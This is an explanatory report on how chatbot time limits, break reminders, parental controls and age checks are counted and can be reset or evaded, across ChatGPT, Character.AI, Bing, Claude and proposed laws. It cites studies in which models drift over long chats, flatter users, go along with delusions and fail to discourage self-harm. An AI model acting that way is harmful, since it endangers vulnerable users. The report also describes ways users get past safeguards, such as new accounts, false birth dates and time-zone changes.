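The users with the strongest motive to evade a limit can therefore face a count that is hard to restart. If Character.AI's daily cap for under-18s added up a teenager's time across all chats and characters, starting a new chat or pausing for half an hour would not have given them more time, and they would have had more reason to try another account or service.

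## Does a new chat reset the risk as well as the count?

Sometimes starting a new chat is itself the safeguard. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question from the user and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the context and start a new topic because, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

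Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that the chatbot told one user that they and their spouse didn't love each other, and insisted to another that the year was still 2022. Microsoft associated such replies with sessions of 15 or more questions, and its cap of five turns ended sessions at a third of that length. It reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. A few days later, Microsoft acknowledged that other users wanted longer chats back and raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*.

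Microsoft said both caps were meant to keep the model from getting confused, but starting a new chat reset only the session cap. Clicking a broom icon cleared the history that could confuse the model and gave the user another five turns. It didn't reset the daily count, which would reach its limit after ten full sessions. The daily cap makes little sense as a way to prevent confusion, since the tenth session starts with no history, just like the first.

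Microsoft's session cap for Bing dealt with a risk that comes from the length of a single chat, and starting a new chat reduces that risk by clearing the history. It doesn't reduce the risks to someone who has been chatting for six hours, depends on the chatbot or is in a suicidal crisis, because that person's state hasn't changed. A user who starts a new chat every hour does what Microsoft wanted Bing users to do, but also avoids any three-hour break reminder that counts each chat separately.

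### How long chats weaken a model's safeguards

OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post on people in distress that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but might give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long time. OpenAI was also researching how to protect someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. A new chat could reduce the risk from long chats, but it would also remove the user's statement of intent, which is the most important information for the model to have.

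The drift happens partly because a model treats the earlier replies in a chat as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, as Anthropic explained in December 2025. If those replies flattered the user or went along with a delusion, the next one probably will too, but a new chat contains no such replies.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested the effect of a longer history by having current models write the next reply in 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before a history, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts in 41.1 percent of cases, up from 30.0 percent.

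The extra messages contained more of the user's delusions and the chatbot's responses to them, so the increase may come from their content rather than their number. This distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to start a new chat, because a new chat removes both. The 30 percent matters more, because if the comparison carries over to ordinary use, dropping those 350 messages would prevent only about a quarter of the failures. But the shorter histories still contained messages, so the test doesn't show how a model would respond in a new chat.

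Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, also found that models got worse at supporting simulated therapy patients as conversations grew longer.

### Signs of distress spread across a chat

A model can also fail by not connecting things the user said at different times. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend. In each of nine scenarios, the user gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version puts all five in the last message, while the other puts one in each of turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

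Two of the support workers set the minimum response they expected for each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. The table gives the share of final replies that met that minimum.

| Model | All five hints in the last message | Hints spread over 21 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |
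| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |

Both versions had 21 turns, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. Spreading out the hints also didn't lower the support workers' expectations much. Only one worker lowered them, and only in one scenario.

Users of the finished products may see different results. The researchers ran the models without standing instructions, safety classifiers or memory. They also scored only the reply at turn 21, so a model that suggested help at turn 16 and didn't repeat the suggestion would score poorly.

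A new chat would make this problem worse. The researchers wrote each hint to fall short of a crisis on its own. If the user had opened a new chat every five turns, each chat would have contained only one hint, and even a perfect model would have had no others to combine it with.

Services staffed by people have had the same difficulty. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some of the cases, the police had assessed each incident on its own.

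### Pressure and recovery

Safeguards can also fail early in a chat. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated patients talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. Each conversation stopped at the first reply that crossed a boundary, for example by promising the patient that they would definitely be fine. The first crossing came at turn 9.21 on average when the patients followed a fixed script of slowly rising pressure, and at turn 4.64 when they adapted to each reply and pushed wherever the model had softened.

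A five-turn cap like Bing's would have come slightly too late for the average conversation with an adaptive patient, and a persistent user could try again in a new chat. The 9.21-turn figure isn't a safe length either, because the script became more demanding as it went on. GPT-5.2 wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients and judged the replies, although the researchers checked the logs for 20 profiles by hand.

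Newer models may recover without a new chat. In its December 2025 tests, Anthropic had newer models take over partway through real conversations between users and older Claude models about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. The older models had handled some of these conversations badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73 percent, compared with 36 percent for the older Opus 4.1.

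The models did much worse when the problem was flattery. In a similar test on conversations where Claude may have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 16.5 percent. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Still, if Claude has spent an evening telling a user that their business plan is brilliant, asking again in a new chat seems like good advice.

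### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic's reminders for long conversations were a way to keep Claude to its instructions without making the user start again. Fitzgerald quotes parts of the text Claude received in 2025 in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Anthropic instructed Claude not to open a reply by calling an idea good or fascinating, to evaluate theories critically, and to avoid reinforcing a user's beliefs if it noticed signs of mania or psychosis.

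Some users hated the reminders. Chat length triggered them, whatever the subject, so Claude could suddenly switch from warm encouragement to criticism. According to Fitzgerald, the reminder text also appeared in Claude's thinking log, a visible record of its reasoning, so users could read an instruction to watch them for symptoms of mental illness. One user he quotes complained that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were.

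Fitzgerald calls this psychological harm, but his article is an opinion piece and gives no count of the people affected. He wants such safeguards to operate where users can't see them. Users would then be spared the text, but they would still experience the change of tone and would no longer know what had caused it.

A user could avoid the reminder by opening a new chat. This did no harm for most of the reminder's instructions, since a new chat starts with Claude's standing instructions fresh and no earlier praise to stay consistent with. But a user who is losing touch with reality is still at risk in a new chat, so the instruction about mania and psychosis shouldn't depend on how long the chat has run.

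By July 2026, Anthropic was putting standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 at the start of every conversation in its apps. They apply from the first message, so starting a new chat doesn't remove them. The wellbeing section of these instructions, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), covers signs of mania and psychosis, as well as problems that become clear only as a conversation develops.

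The reminder was still in use at that point. The Opus 5 prompt lists it among six that Anthropic may send. According to the prompt, the reminder is meant to help Claude keep its instructions over long conversations, and Claude should follow it only when relevant. That might soften the complaint about sudden criticism. The prompt doesn't include the reminder's wording or the conversation length that triggers it. Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off, so it is less certain what users get in other chats.

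Starting again doesn't always clear the history. Anthropic says that when Claude ends a conversation, the user can open a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue in a new branch. A branch keeps everything before the edited message. If the software treated the branch as a new chat, the counter would start at zero with a long history still in place, and a safeguard meant for long histories would trigger too late.

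### What memory carries into a new chat

Memory features bring part of the old relationship into a new chat. The software gives the model saved notes about the user or passages it finds by searching their past chats. The chatbot may still mention the user's sister by name and bring up what she and the user argued about, even though a per-chat counter has gone back to zero.

When a chatbot remembers earlier chats, users lose less by starting a new one, and the counter becomes a poorer guide to how long someone has been talking to what they experience as the same companion. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory was on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans in August 2026.

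Memory can also bring back some of the risk that a new chat would otherwise remove. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) noted that ChatGPT's ability to refer to previous conversations made it harder to keep safeguards consistent. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how memories of a user's emotional state or circumstances can make a harmful request seem more justified. The paper's remedy is to have the model write itself a two-to-four-sentence warning against using memories to soften its response.

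The Opus 5 prompt has a related instruction about weapons. Claude should stop if the conversation as a whole amounts to an attack plan, even when a summary of an earlier session shows that it has already helped.

Information relevant to safety may not carry over to a new chat, even when other details do. Claude's memory leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them, and users can edit or delete anything it has saved. There are good privacy reasons for this, but if someone mentioned both their thesis and their depression last week, Claude might remember the thesis in a new chat and not the depression.

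### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI records this information in safety summaries, notes that it announced in May 2026 and distinguishes from ordinary memory. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time that it doesn't specify.

The summaries address the case OpenAI raised in August 2025, in which someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. They could also help a chatbot recognize the risk in a request that looks harmless on its own, such as a question about medication doses, if the user revealed an intent to self-harm in an earlier chat.

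In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, they improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others.

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI didn't publish. If the 39 percent is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 50 to 69.5 percent of responses, or from 20 to 27.8 percent. OpenAI also designed the tests around difficult cases, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT misses a warning sign in ordinary use.

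The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because an error in a summary can make ChatGPT cautious in later chats without the user being able to see why.

Some of OpenAI's other measures depend less on a single chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious concern. The nomination belongs to the user, so a new chat doesn't cancel it.

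OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) also describes a plan to send conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user chose. The switch depends on what the conversation contains, so if the software looks only at the current chat, a user who starts a new one will return to the model they chose until they show distress again.

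In the same post, OpenAI promised parents a way to switch off memory and chat history on a teenager's account. Without memory, a new chat is a cleaner break from an attachment that has built up over weeks, but the model might also lack earlier signs that the teenager is in trouble. OpenAI describes safety summaries as separate from memory, which suggests that they could still work when memory is off, but the company hasn't specified whether they do.

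The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, although OpenAI may extend the method to fields such as biology and cyber security. They don't cover dependence or long hours of use. Suppose someone talks to ChatGPT for nine hours a day across a dozen chats and never mentions hurting anyone. With memory on, each new chat can begin with details of their life, but it has no record of how long they have been talking unless some other safeguard adds up their time.

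## How far does changing account, device or service defeat a limit?

Software can't count a person's time directly, so it adds up the time recorded under some identifier, such as a login or a phone, and treats the total as one person's use. A running total for the whole account would catch someone who talks to ChatGPT for nine hours a day across a dozen chats, but it would miss any time they spent on a second account.

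The benefit of a second account depends on whom the limit covers. If every account gets two hours a day, each extra account adds two hours. But Character.AI's two-hour cap covered only minors, so a teenager who registered as an adult avoided it entirely. Such a limit depends more on how the operator determines users' ages than on how it measures time.

A user who changes account usually loses more than one who opens a new chat, because old chats, saved memories and any paid subscription stay with the old account. A student who only wants help with algebra loses almost nothing. Someone attached to one companion may find the loss hard to accept, although they could paste in a description of its personality, as they could in a new chat.

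### What ties a count to a person

An operator can attach a count to several kinds of identifier. Any limit based on one of these fails when the user switches to something it doesn't cover, and preventing this usually means collecting more information about people.

| What the count or limit relies on | Switches that defeat it | What the operator would need to learn to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
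| Login | A second account, or use without logging in | Which accounts belong to the same person |
| Device identifier | Another phone or computer | Which devices a person uses, and who else uses them |
| Payment card | A free account, or a parent's card | Billing details for every user, including those who pay nothing |
| Link to a parent's account | Unlinking, or a new account the parent doesn't know about | Which adult is responsible for which child |
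| Age check | A false birth date, or a parent's account | A face scan, or a profile of what the user talks about and when |
| Identity document | Someone else's document | The legal identity behind each account |

Switching to another company's chatbot defeats all time-based limits unless the companies share records, and it requires no deception. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, cites a 2026 survey in which 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot. Only 40 percent mentioned ChatGPT, so many children probably already use something else.

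An age check alone doesn't stop someone from having several accounts. Suppose a 15-year-old truthfully completes the check on three accounts. Each is treated as an under-18 account with its own two-hour daily limit, so the child can get six hours a day in total. To enforce a single limit, the operator would also have to know that the same child owns all three accounts.

Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* describes how the main kinds of age check fail. Government ID is fairly reliable for people who have it, but 2.6 million Americans have none, and many of the 34.5 million without an up-to-date one would also have trouble. Linking a credit card only works for people who have a suitable one. Apple can vouch for a user's age from the birth date entered during phone setup, but a child might use a second phone or persuade a parent to enter a false date. Software that estimates age from behaviour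 is less reliable for people close to the cutoff, since a user aged 17 and a half behaves much like one who has just turned 18.

Age checks also reveal information about the adults who have to prove they aren't children. A store of passport details or face scans attracts hackers, and Transformer notes that companies could use the data for advertising, or governments for surveillance. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy.

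A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, could reduce this loss of privacy by letting someone prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. Alexis Hancock, also of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thinks the benefit is limited because companies can still work out a person's identity from other signals. The method also does little to enforce a time limit, because a proof that reveals only an age group can't show that the same person has already used two hours under another account. To show that, the proof would need a label that stayed the same each time, and the operator could then use the label to link the accounts.

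### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI's two-hour cap gave teenagers a stronger reason to switch accounts than its hourly notice did. According to Fortune, the company planned to lower the cap before it closed open-ended chat to under-18s on 25 November 2025. After that, a teenager who wanted to keep talking to a character had to pass as an adult or use another service.

Passing as an adult had been easy because Character.AI asked users for their date of birth but didn't verify it, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. In Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*, reporters tried the same characters on accounts registered to users aged 14, 16, 17 and over 18. The adult account could reach all of them, but the under-18 accounts couldn't reach those based on certain films and real people. This tested a restriction on content rather than time, but a time limit for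 minors also has to sort accounts by age.

Character.AI announced a new age-checking system along with the ban. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, the system mostly relied on login information, platform activity and third-party signals. Some users would have to send an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which would delete it after a week. Character.AI would never have access to the document.

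Soon after the ban took effect, the campaign group ParentsTogether reported in *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* that the company had checked the ages of existing children's accounts but didn't verify new adult accounts. A child could therefore open a new account with a false birth date. This is compatible with PiunikaWeb's description, since a system that estimates age from activity has nothing to examine when someone signs up. The system might still detect the child later.

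None of these reports measured how many teenagers did this. They show that giving a false age would have worked, at least at first, and required no technical skill. Teenagers would have lost the chats and characters in their old accounts, and some may have decided that starting again wasn't worth it.

Information an operator collects to enforce a limit can outlast the limit. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that 40 attorneys general had raised concerns about the company's privacy practices and asked for protections in any sale of its business or assets. Persona's one-week limit covered identity documents but not the record of activity from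 which Character.AI estimated most users' ages.

### ChatGPT's parental controls

OpenAI's first parental controls, introduced in September 2025, required a parent to link their account to a teenager's through an email invitation that the teenager had to accept. In *ChatGPT*, an article on the Greek news site LiFO, a father described getting round the controls in five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. The new account was not linked to a parent's, so the restrictions did not apply to it.

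The father ran his test before OpenAI began predicting users' ages. In January 2026, the company announced that it would automatically place users it judged to be minors in an under-18 version of ChatGPT. According to Common Sense Media, the prediction is based on how old the account is, when and how the user uses it, what they talk about and the age they give.

OpenAI then combined its protections for minors in a version for 13- to 17-year-olds, announced on 18 August 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Anyone who gives an age in that range, or whom the software estimates to be under 18, gets this version automatically. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that this applies whatever birth date is on the account. In principle, then, a teenager who signs up as an adult should still get the teen version.

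### Can a teenager stay out of the teen version?

Common Sense Media tested whether OpenAI would detect young teenagers using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and outside school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13. OpenAI moved none of the accounts to the teen version and never asked the testers to verify their age.

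In some replies, ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13. Common Sense Media worries that a parent who saw such a reply would assume the teen protections were on. Whether state laws apply may also depend on whether such a reply counts as knowledge, where those laws cover only operators who know a user is a minor.

Seven days may be too short a test for software that considers an account's age and habits. OpenAI might need several weeks of use before it moves an account, especially if it wants to avoid moving adults by mistake. But if the prediction takes three weeks, a teenager could avoid it by opening a new adult account every two weeks, because each one starts with no history. And OpenAI shouldn't need weeks of supporting evidence when a user plainly states that they are 13.

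If OpenAI moved accounts to the teen version sooner, it would wrongly move more adults. Those adults would have to accept the teen restrictions or prove their age through an outside identity service.

When a teenager uses a parent's account, the software has to assign one age to two people, based on a mix of chats such as the parent's tax questions and the teenager's algebra. If it assigns the parent's age, the teenager avoids the limits; otherwise, the limits apply to both of them.

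These gaps also affect OpenAI's statistics. OpenAI reports that fewer than 2 percent of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, but this figure can include only users the company recognises as teenagers. A 15-year-old using an adult account is counted as an adult. If the heaviest users are the most likely to leave the teen version, the figure will understate heavy use among teenagers.

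### What a teenager can change without leaving

Teenagers can also remove a parent's control without leaving the teen version of ChatGPT. Common Sense Media found that they can unlink from a parent at any time. The parent then stops receiving safety notifications, and only the teenager can set Quiet Hours, the times when ChatGPT is unavailable.

When a parent sets Quiet Hours, the whole app shuts down, so opening a new chat doesn't restore access. But the schedule followed the clock on the teenager's device, and testers could get round it by changing the device's time zone. Common Sense Media recommends enforcing the hours against the parent's schedule. This would prevent the workaround without identifying anyone more closely, because OpenAI already has the account and the schedule.

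A teenager may not need to switch accounts to avoid the teen version's break reminder either. NBC Palm Springs reported that the reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, which sounds as if it counts all use on the account. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half of use. No reminder appeared during three-hour sessions in which testers sent close to 400 prompts across different chats.

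Common Sense Media concludes that the reminder seems to track single chats. Two reminders are weak evidence for that, but the three-hour sessions are hard to reconcile with a reminder based on the account's total time. The feature may not have been working yet, since OpenAI released some of the announced features more than four weeks after the launch.

Even a true account-wide total would not include time spent on a second account. Someone could chat for 89 minutes of every three hours on each of two accounts, or 178 minutes out of every 180, without either account reaching 90 minutes.

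### What else a new account resets

A new account may reset both the time counter and the history that triggers a warning to a parent. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent and had testers discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Its other crisis tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. It inferred that alerts depend on the history built up in an account rather than on how serious a single message is.

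OpenAI disputes this. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) quotes the company arguing that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. Common Sense Media rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than that and others for longer. The accounts linked for less than three hours provide little evidence. Those linked for longer support the inference, but it's hard to know how strongly without the number of accounts in each group.

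Under both explanations, a new account is less protected for a while. If Common Sense Media is right, the account lacks the history that leads to an alert. If OpenAI is right, parents get no alerts for the first three hours after linking. In either case, an account that the teenager keeps secret has no parent to alert.

Common Sense Media has a stake in the subject because it sponsored California's Adam's Law, the Los Angeles Times reports. The law, which OpenAI also endorsed, will require age assurance, crisis referrals and parental alerts from July 2027. The newspaper also notes that the institute behind the tests gets part of its funding from industry. These interests don't explain the results on adult accounts, which don't depend on when the parental link became active.

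### A lockout under a second name

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limit that a person in crisis could escape by changing account. The *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (SB 3368), which Senator Sue Rezin introduced on 4 February 2026, would require operators of companion chatbots to look for users who express thoughts of self-harm. Operators would have to lock these users out of the chatbot for at least 24 hours, or at least three days for minors, and show them how to contact a suicide crisis organisation.

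The lockout has a fixed end, so pausing or opening a new chat wouldn't shorten it. But if the operator applied it to the account, the user could return to the same chatbot as soon as they registered another account. The father in LiFO's article did this with ChatGPT in five minutes. The new account would also lack the message that caused the lockout.

As introduced, the bill applies the limit to a person, defining a "covered user" as someone in Illinois who uses a chatbot and requiring the operator to prohibit that user's continued use. An operator that knew a second account belonged to the same person would therefore struggle to defend blocking only the first. But the operator must use only "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods", and the Attorney General would decide which methods qualify.

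The bill lists techniques for the Attorney General to consider, including ways to determine a user's age and detect thoughts of self-harm. It doesn't mention ways to recognise a locked-out user who returns under another name. But operators would have to look for vulnerabilities in their systems, and the Attorney General could treat second accounts as a vulnerability.

The bill's privacy rule makes this harder. If an operator collected information to determine age or obtain parental consent, it could use that information only for those purposes and would have to delete it immediately afterwards. Suppose a user proves their age with a driving licence, expresses suicidal thoughts and then opens a second account with the same licence. The operator couldn't keep the information from the first check to compare with the second. The rule makes an exception for information that an operator needs to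 comply with other laws, but the lockout is part of the same act. To recognise the person, the operator would have to collect something else, such as a device identifier.

The bill would also bar minors from companion chatbots until a parent gave verifiable consent, so a parent might notice a request for a second account. A 16-year-old who successfully claimed to be 19 would avoid both the request and the three-day lockout, and would face at most the 24-hour lockout.

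The bill also wouldn't require operators to tell one another about a lockout. A user could go straight to another company's chatbot, which would have no record of what they had said.

### Playing-time limits in video games

Governments have tried much stricter limits on video games. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The system cut off their connection at midnight under this law, which *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan* calls the Cinderella Act.

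Like the night-time ban in some Chinese companion apps, the law had no usage count for children to reset, but it depended on the age attached to the login. A child playing at 1 a.m. under a parent's name would appear to be an adult, and the ban didn't cover offline games.

China combined a time limit with identity checks. According to *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, a study of rural Chinese adolescents, regulators had been developing a real-name system for online games since 2005. In November 2019 they told companies to strictly enforce real-name registration and logins, and to limit minors to an hour and a half of play on ordinary days and three hours on official holidays. Stricter rules followed in 2021.

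A real-name login makes it harder to open a second account in the same name, but a child can still use an adult's account. The 2019 rule might also have let children get more time by changing service. The study describes the rule as a limit on how much time game companies could provide. If each company counted only its own games, a child could start a new hour and a half by switching to another company's game.

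Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, found no evidence that China's limits had reduced heavy play in one segment of the games industry. Those limits used real-name login, which is a much stronger check than a birth date the user types in. If heavy gaming can continue under them, a chatbot cap that relies on a self-declared age probably won't stop a determined teenager.

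Children may have used borrowed accounts to get round the limits, but the finding has other possible explanations. Companies may not have enforced the rules. The limits could also have worked on children without changing the overall amount of heavy gaming much, if most heavy players were adults. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know who was playing on each account, which the operator doesn't know either.

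### Counting across companies

Gambling offers a model for a limit that follows a person from one company to another. In Britain, people who want to stop gambling online can register once with GAMSTOP, and every online gambling company licensed in Great Britain must then check the register and turn them away. They can still get round the exclusion by using an unlicensed site or a friend's account.

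A similar register for chatbots would need much more information to enforce a time limit. GAMSTOP only has to record that a person has excluded themselves. If a teenager had two hours a day across all chatbots, each company would have to report the teenager's use as it happened and look up the total from the others. The register would then show when the teenager talks to chatbots and which ones.

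Illinois's lockout would be technically easier to share, since each company would only need to know that someone is barred until tomorrow. But the bar would reveal to every company that checked the register that the person had expressed thoughts of self-harm. Unlike people who gamble and choose to register with GAMSTOP, a user under the Illinois bill would not have chosen the lockout, and might avoid mentioning suicidal thoughts if they knew that other companies would find out.

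A chatbot register would also have an equivalent of the unlicensed site, because some AI models are free to download and run on a personal computer, with no company to check a register or count the time.

The phone gives parents a simpler way to total a child's chatbot time across companies. ParentsTogether points them to the screen-time settings on iPhones and Android phones, which show how long a child spends in each app. A limit set there can cover several chatbots at once, whichever accounts the child uses, without any chatbot company having to learn who the child is. The limit stops working when the child switches to another device. An operator's account-wide count can include time on a school laptop, but not time in a different company's app.

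## How can an operator define the count so that the safeguard seldom fires?

An operator can keep a three-hour reminder rare, even when no user tries to avoid it, by choosing what adds to the count and what resets it. Most of the choices that lower the count also have ordinary engineering reasons, so an outsider can't tell from the counter's design alone why the operator chose it.

An operator has an incentive to make reminders rare, since a reminder interrupts someone who is using the product, and they may stop. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), a law firm's guide, mentions several lawsuits whose allegations include putting engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, but that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Annoying reminders could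 also make people return less often. But an operator can also have a financial reason to prefer shorter chats, because on a flat monthly subscription each extra hour adds computing costs and no revenue.

None of this shows that a company has deliberately narrowed a count. OpenAI's and Character.AI's announcements and Google's YouTube help page don't explain why each company counts as it does.

### Choices that lower the count

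If the software already stores messages by chat, a separate timer for each chat is the simplest to build. It also keeps break reminders rare, because most chats end long before the threshold. Companion apps can time each character separately, since each usually has its own history.

A very short idle timeout prevents an abandoned chat from counting as use. But with a timeout of two minutes, the counter stays at zero for someone who spends three minutes on each long reply.

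Counting time only while the app is in the foreground (open on the screen) has a similar justification, since people leave apps running and walk away. The rule works well for typing, but it may count none of the time someone spends in a voice conversation while cooking with the phone locked.

An operator might leave voice conversations out of the count. Voice may run on separate software with its own records, and a pop-up doesn't help someone who isn't looking at the screen. The chatbot could speak the reminder instead, but that interrupts the conversation more than a pop-up does, so the operator has a commercial reason not to build it.

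A timer held in the app's memory is lost when the app closes, and saving it takes extra work. YouTube's reminder restarts when the user closes the app or switches devices. Counting separately on each device has a privacy advantage, because the operator never has to receive the total, but this reason is much weaker for a chatbot whose operator already stores every message under the user's account to sync chats across devices. That operator can calculate the total from the message times it already has.

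Some operators already produce such totals for other purposes. eSafety notes that Character.AI's parental tools include reports on the time a child spends on the service, and TechRadar reported before their release that they would also show which characters the child talked to most. An operator that can tell parents how long a child spends on the service would struggle to argue that it can't add up time across characters for a reminder. Neither source explains how Character.AI measures the time or whether its hourly notice uses the same measurement.

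### Not learning the user's age

An operator can also avoid having to give a teenager break reminders by not finding out their age, because California's law requires the reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. Operators do have a legitimate reason not to check, since age checks collect sensitive information about everybody.

ZwillGen expects another California law, AB 1043, to make this harder. It requires operating systems and app stores to collect age information, and requires apps to request a user's age range when the user downloads or launches them. A developer can't rely on that range alone if it has its own clear and convincing information that the user's age is different.

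The duty to request a user's age range doesn't seem to cover websites. An operator might therefore treat a user as 15 in its app and as an adult in a browser, where they would get no break reminder. ZwillGen advises operators to attach the age to the account, which would close this gap for anyone who logs in.

### What companies disclose

When OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025, it left "long sessions" undefined and said it would "keep tuning when and how they show up", so nobody outside the company could check the reminders. Reporters had to guess what OpenAI was measuring. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) described reminders about how long people had been using the service, while Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* described a response to one particularly long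 chat. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* noted that OpenAI hadn't announced how often the reminders would appear.

The description for teenagers is now more specific, at 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a threshold for adults.

A company that has never run such a reminder has good reason to tune the threshold, because it can't know in advance which one helps people, and a published number shouldn't stop it from improving. But tuning can also make reminders rarer without anyone intending to disable them. Suppose a company tests thresholds of two, three and four hours and keeps whichever brings the most users back the following week. If reminders annoy people, the company will keep four hours, and its next test might compare four hours with five.

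Character.AI's statement on its two-hour cap, as quoted by Fortune, doesn't specify when the day begins or whether silence in an open chat counts.

Google lists what resets YouTube's timer and what the timer leaves out in two bullet points on a help page. According to the same page, the reminder is on by default for users aged 13 to 17 and off for adults. The timer misses a lot of viewing, but a parent can work out what it will miss by reading the page. A chatbot operator could publish its own counting rules in a short paragraph. This would tell users how to restart the count, but that matters little if they can dismiss the reminder anyway.

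### What a narrow definition could cost

According to Davis Polk, New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the companion law, and can ask a court to order it to stop. A full year at the maximum would come to about $5.5 million, which could put a small companion app out of business but would be a minor cost for a company the size of OpenAI. The attorney general would also have to persuade a court that the operator had misread the word "continuing", which the law doesn't define.

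California's law has no civil penalties, but people harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. ZwillGen notes that they don't have to prove a financial loss and that repeated violations could add up. If a court treated each missing reminder as a violation, an operator that missed one reminder for each of 10,000 teenagers could owe $10 million.

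Such a case would be hard to start. A teenager who should have had a reminder at nine o'clock would see nothing unusual when it didn't appear. They would need to know that it was due, show that its absence harmed them, and get the operator's records to prove how long they had been chatting.

Consumer-protection law generally forbids companies to mislead people about a product's features, including those that no chatbot law requires. If an operator advertised a break reminder "after an hour on our app" but restarted the clock for every character, a regulator could argue that the claim was deceptive. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had broken its promise of reminders during "long sessions", since almost any threshold fits those words. A company that publishes an exact rule therefore takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, which is a good reason to make disclosure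 compulsory rather than voluntary.

### Colorado's draft definition

Colorado has gone furthest towards defining the count. The state's 2026 bill became the Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act doesn't require the attorney general to write rules, but according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, he believed rules would make operators' duties clearer. His office filed a draft on 11 August 2026.

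The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines a continuous interaction as a sequence of exchanges between a user and a service that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity". The interaction may run across several threads or chatbot profiles. The definition applies to the disclosures for minors and for everyone else.

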